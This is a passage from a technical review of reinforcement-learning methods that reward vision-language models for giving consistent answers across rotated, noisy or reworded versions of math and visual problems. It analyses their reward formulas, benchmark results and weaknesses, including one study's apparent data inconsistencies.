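1. If the wording of the question suggests that rotation could change the answer, the method uses ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, a program makes a rotated copy of the picture.
2. The model writes half of its answers from the original picture and half from the rotated one.
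3. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1.
4. The program pairs the first answer to the original with the first answer to the rotated copy, the second with the second, and so on. If both answers in a pair are correct and agree, each earns a bonus λ.
5. All the rewards go into a single GRPO group, which gives each answer its advantage.
6. The update trains the model on each answer together with the picture it came from.

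The agreement check in step 4 is mostly redundant, since two correct answers to the same problem normally agree. It matters only if the program accepts different forms of an answer, such as √336 and 4√21.

With a bonus of 0.5, the triangle example gives these results:

| Pairs | Picture | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Original | Right | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| 1 and 2 | Rotated | Right | 1.5 | +0.82 |
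| 3 and 4 | Original | Right | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | Rotated | Wrong | 0 | −1.63 |

The eight rewards have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.61. The original picture gave no training signal in its own group, but here two of its answers have a positive advantage.

Some of this signal comes from the shared group and would exist without the bonus. With λ = 0, the six right answers would each get an advantage of +0.58 and the two wrong ones −1.73. The bonus raises the advantages in pairs 1 and 2. It also lowers the advantage of the original's correct answers in pairs 3 and 4 to zero because their partners were wrong.

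Zou and colleagues use 0.5 as their default bonus. They sample only four answers per problem, so each picture gets two.

### What the bonus rewards

Let p₀ be the probability that the model solves the original picture and p₁ the probability that it solves the rotated one. The rewards for correctness average (p₀ + p₁)/2. The model writes the two answers in a pair independently, so both are right with probability p₀p₁, and in that case each earns λ. The expected average reward is therefore

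$$J=\frac{p_0+p_1}{2}+\lambda p_0p_1.$$

The slopes show how much the reward rises as the model gets better at each picture:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_0}=\frac{1}{2}+\lambda p_1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_1}=\frac{1}{2}+\lambda p_0.$$

With plain augmentation, which adds rotated pictures without a bonus, both slopes are 0.5. With λ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.5, the slope is 0.75 for the original and 0.95 for the rotated picture. The weaker view has the larger slope because the model is right more often on the other view.

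The algorithm's push is smaller than this because its update credits each answer only with its own reward, which counts for half of the pair's average. The extra term is therefore λ/2 times the partner's success rate. Before GRPO's normalization, the slopes in the example would be 0.625 and 0.725. The weaker view still gets the larger push, but the difference is half as big.

The bonus gives the model no reason to prefer reading the labels over guessing from a familiar drawing, although Zou and colleagues write that it penalizes dependence on the view. Suppose the model sometimes gets 4√21 for the original triangle by reading the labels, and sometimes by recognizing the drawing and guessing. It answers the rotated picture separately, so its chance of success there doesn't depend on how it solved the original. If that chance is 50%, either kind of answer has an expected reward of 1 + 0.5 ×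 0.5 = 1.25.

A model that guesses from the familiar drawing should be wrong more often when the picture is rotated, so the ordinary reward for correctness will discourage guessing on rotated pictures. But plain augmentation has the same effect.

The bonus changes which patterns of success score higher. For the same average success rate, J is higher when the model does equally well on both pictures. Rates of 0.7 and 0.7 give J = 0.945, while 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.925. J is also higher when success is reliable. A model that solves each of two problems half the time from either picture averages 0.625, while one that always solves the first and never the second averages 0.75. The product p₀p₁ is the probability that two answers, one from each picture, agree because both are right, so the bonus rewards a form of consistency. It does this by giving correctness more weight when the model already succeeds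 on the other picture, and it does not specifically reward better reasoning.

### Accuracy after SFT, GRPO and ConsistRoll

Zou and colleagues trained three backbones on the same 8,082 math and logic problems. The table shows the average of nine math and logic scores.

| Backbone | Before training | SFT | GRPO | ConsistRoll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.1 | 37.5 | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.3 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
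| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.1 | 45.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 |

SFT lowered accuracy in all three models, while GRPO raised it slightly. This comparison is better controlled than those between released models, because both methods used the same backbones and problems. But Zou and colleagues report only one SFT run per backbone and don't measure how consistent the resulting models are across pictures.

ConsistRoll beats GRPO by 2.2 points for the 7B model, but a third of that comes from a very small test, the mathematics part of JMMMU, where the score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%. All the Qwen2.5 scores on this test are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that it has 30 questions and that the rise is two extra correct answers. Without this test, the advantage is about 1.7 points.

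Zou and colleagues also added their method to Hint-GRPO, an RL method that gives the model hints. The 7B model's average rose from 50.6 to 53.7, but most of that gain came from the same small test, where its score rose from 30.0% to 46.7%. The average gain on the other eight tests was 1.4 points.

On general image questions, the 7B backbone averaged 71.8 before training, 67.8 after GRPO and 72.3 after ConsistRoll. Almost all of the difference between the two methods comes from LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a test of open-ended answers that contributes four of the seven scores in the average. The overall score on this test was 75.8 before training, 68.3 after GRPO and 76.1 after ConsistRoll. On two of the other three benchmarks, GQA and MMBench, the methods differ by at most 0.2 points. On general images, therefore, ConsistRoll mainly avoided the loss that GRPO caused.

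### Comparing the bonus with plain augmentation

If rotated pictures alone are enough, a run without the bonus (λ = 0) should do as well as a run with it. Zou and colleagues compared the two on the 7B model. The table shows the overall scores, which combine math, general and hallucination tests.

| Training | Math and logic | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.6 | 54.9 |
| Both pictures, λ = 0 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
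| Both pictures, λ = 0.1 | 51.5 | 56.3 |
| Both pictures, λ = 0.3 | 51.5 | 56.4 |
| Both pictures, λ = 0.5 | 52.8 | 57.5 |
| Both pictures, λ = 0.7 | 51.5 | 56.1 |
| Both pictures, λ = 1.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 |

They conclude that augmentation alone is not enough and that the bonus is the main source of improvement. The default bonus beats λ = 0 by 2.1 points overall, but the other positive values of λ, including 0.8, beat it by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. Choosing the best value after seeing these scores makes the bonus look more effective than it probably is. Each setting also has only one reported run. The run without a bonus scored lowest of the seven, which would happen one time in seven if the bonus had no effect.

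It isn't clear what the λ = 0 run tested. The main text calls it GRPO with data augmentation, but the appendix says this is true only if each picture has its own group, because a shared group would still compare rewards across pictures. If the run used a shared group, the study has no test of plain augmentation.

Another run gave the bonus for agreement without checking that the answers were right. A model could get this bonus every time by giving the same answer to every question. The run scored 50.3 on math and logic, the same as the backbone. Its three scores on HallusionBench, a test of hallucination, are identical to those of the default run, so someone may have copied them by mistake.

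### Do the answers change less after rotation?

Zou and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen2.5 model on 754 GeoQA geometry problems, each with an original and a rotated picture. They counted how often rotation turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Result unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78 | 57 | 82.1% |
| After GRPO | 65 | 55 | 84.1% |
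| After ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | 87.5% |

In the last column, a result counts as unchanged if the model's answers to the two pictures are both right or both wrong, even if the wrong answers differ, such as 50 degrees for one picture and 115 for the other. The share of matching answers after ConsistRoll is therefore at most 87.5%, and could be much lower.

GRPO alone reduced the changes from 135 to 120, a drop of 2.0 percentage points, which is about the size of its standard error. ConsistRoll reduced them by a further 26, or 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so the evidence for this improvement is suggestive but borderline. These standard errors treat the models' results as independent. A paired test could be more precise, but it would need the results for each problem.

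More seriously, the table has no row for augmentation without the bonus. ConsistRoll trained on rotated pictures and GRPO didn't, so practice with rotation could explain the whole difference. Higher accuracy could also explain some of it, and Zou and colleagues don't report accuracy on these problems. They didn't test SFT here either.

They also report fewer changes for Qwen3-VL-4B, with 91 after GRPO and 57 after ConsistRoll. Out of 754 results, those counts leave 87.9% and 92.4% unchanged, but the paper gives 88.15% and 91.85%. The model's percentage before training doesn't match its count either. More results are unchanged after ConsistRoll than after GRPO by both the counts and the percentages, but the figures need checking.

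Rotation is also one of the easier changes for models to handle, and on MathLens it lowered accuracy much less than extra lines did. ConsistRoll hasn't been tested on clutter, new letters or a new drawing style, so we don't know whether training on rotated images helps with those.

### Equivalent questions about one picture

In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) keep the picture fixed and change the question. For a photograph of a baseball game, they ask whether the batter has hit the ball and whether the ball is flying toward or away from him. A model that answers "yes" and "toward" contradicts itself.

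For training, GPT-4.1 wrote pairs of questions and answers for 5,000 photographs. Many of its answers were wrong, so the researchers added a reward for consistency that they expected to tolerate such mistakes. The model answers each question eight times, and the program pairs the answers in order. With the default weight of 0.5, the rewards are:

| Answer | Its partner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 |
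| Right | Wrong | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

Unlike ConsistRoll, this method rewards two wrong answers. If p is the model's success rate on the partner question, a right answer receives on average 0.5 + p more reward than a wrong one. When the model usually gets the partner question wrong, the consistency reward weakens but does not reverse the incentive to answer correctly.

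Without the accuracy reward, a right answer earns p − 0.5 more than a wrong one, so wrong answers earn more if the partner is usually wrong. Jing and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5 model with only the consistency reward and still raised its share of consistent pairs from 41.9% to 67.1%. The model's scores on their benchmark before training imply that it already got about 62% of individual questions right, so the reward would usually have favored right answers.

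They present this result as a gain without strict supervision, but their program needs GPT-4.1's answers to calculate the reward because it counts two answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong.

They also compared SFT and RL on the same backbone and training set. ConVBench is their own test, with 686 images and two equivalent questions about each. V*Bench is a visual search test that differs from the training data. All figures are percentages.

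| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | ConVBench, consistent | ConVBench, both right | V*Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| SFT | 72.6 | 67.0 | 57.7 |
| RL | 69.3 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 73.8 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

SFT raised consistency by 30.7 points, slightly more than RL did. SFT on problems with images can therefore make answers more consistent when the training examples come in matching pairs. However, SFT lowered accuracy on V*Bench, while RL raised it by almost 16 points. RL after SFT more than recovered that loss and gave the best scores on ConVBench, but its accuracy on V*Bench was still lower than that of RL alone.

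The jump in consistency may not mean that the model understands pictures better. Most of the questions have two possible answers, so two random guesses would agree half the time, and the backbone was consistent less often than that. It may have favoured certain options or had trouble with the answer format. Training could have raised consistency just by fixing these problems.

Most of the gain also seems to come from the paired questions. Replacing them with 5,000 examples from another dataset lowered the RL model's consistency from 69.3% to 49.9%, while reducing the weight of the consistency reward from 0.5 to 0.3 lowered it only to 67.4%. The run with the reduced weight still has a consistency reward, although Jing and colleagues label it as having none. A run on the same pairs with the weight set to zero would show how much the reward adds.

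Their study covers agreement between questions, not between renderings. They acknowledge this limitation and leave consistency across images with the same meaning to future work.

### Sharing answers between pictures

Two earlier methods also group together answers to different versions of a problem, but give no bonus for agreement. *NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) varies only the amount of random noise in the picture. The model writes six answers from the clean picture and six from a noisy one, and GRPO compares all twelve. The update then treats every answer as a response to the clean picture, so if the model solves the triangle problem from a noisy copy, it learns to give that solution for the clean diagram.

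Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 2,100 geometry problems raised its average accuracy on five other benchmarks from 53.3% to 57.2% with GRPO and to 59.2% with NoisyRollout. The comparison was repeated with four random orderings of the data, and NoisyRollout scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher than GRPO each time. These results are more reliable than those from a single run, but they measure accuracy rather than whether the model gives the same answers to clean and noisy pictures.

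Liu and colleagues also tried training the model on each answer together with the picture it came from, as ConsistRoll does, but this gave no meaningful improvement over GRPO. They suggest that this change reduced their method to ordinary augmentation. ConsistRoll improved only slightly without its bonus, which fits this result, although one study used noise and the other used rotation.

*R1-ShareVL* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with Share-GRPO, which varies both the question and the picture. GPT-4o reworded each question. During training, a program rotated some pictures or added noise to them, and added a note to the question describing the change.

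The method computes two advantages for each answer, one by comparing it with the answers to all versions of the problem and another by comparing it with the answers to its own version. It also trains the model to give each answer in response to the versions it wasn't written for, using only the first advantage. With three versions, each answer serves as a training example three times.

Suppose the model always solves the original triangle and never the rotated one. Under ordinary GRPO, it learns nothing from either group. Share-GRPO gives the original's answers a positive advantage and trains the model to produce them when given the rotated picture. This teaches the same answer for both pictures more directly than ConsistRoll's bonus, which the model can't get until it solves the rotated picture by itself. But a shared solution may not fit the rotated picture. For example, "CD is the vertical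 line" could be true in the original and false after rotation, even though the final answer is the same.

On MathLens, R1-ShareVL's consistency rate was higher than its accuracy would predict. Sharing answers may have helped, but the other models were trained on different problems, so the comparison can't isolate that effect.

### Costs and unsafe changes

ConsistRoll needs no more answers than GRPO, but each picture gets only half as many. Grouping the answers to both pictures can still make a training signal more likely. If a model is right 90% of the time on the original picture and 50% on the rotated one, four answers to the original would all be right or all be wrong 66% of the time, giving GRPO no training signal. With two answers to each picture in a shared group, that would happen only about 20% of the time.

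With two answers per picture, however, the bonus depends heavily on which answer each one is paired with. Comparing each answer with all the answers to the other picture would reduce this randomness without generating more answers. When Jing and colleagues tried this with their paired questions, it didn't improve consistency, which was 66.8%, compared with 67.1% for simple pairs.

Some changes to the pictures can also make training fail. Liu and colleagues found that rotation and cropping often made NoisyRollout unstable, which they blame on the loss of important visual information. Another possible reason is that their method trains on the clean picture with answers written for the rotated one. Raising the initial noise setting from 500 to 550 lowered accuracy on the training benchmark's test set from 54.9% to 39.6%, about the same as before training, and at 600 the training broke down.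 They reduce the noise as training continues, and without this reduction, accuracy on the same test set was only 43.9%.

Noise was less effective than rotation in ConsistRoll. With noise, the 7B model averaged 52.0 on math and logic, compared with 52.8 with rotation. On the hallucination tests, the version with noise scored 45.2, below GRPO's 46.3.

A change that alters the right answer creates a worse problem, because the program still marks both pictures against the original answer. Suppose a question asks for the number on a sign, and rotation turns a 6 into a 9. If the model reads both pictures correctly, it answers 6 and 9, earns 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and gets no bonus. If it answers 6 both times, it earns 1.5 for each. The method would train the model to ignore what the rotated picture shows. Plain augmentation also rewards the wrong answer, but the bonus increases that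 reward.

Zou and colleagues warn that pictures with a lot of text, detailed counting and questions about position may be unsuitable for this reason. Their filter checks only the wording of the question, so it wouldn't catch the sign. It would be safer to generate each picture from a list of facts and calculate its correct answer separately, as DynaMath does for its variants. The program could then compare each answer with the correct one for its picture and give the bonus when both are right, even if the two correct answers differ.
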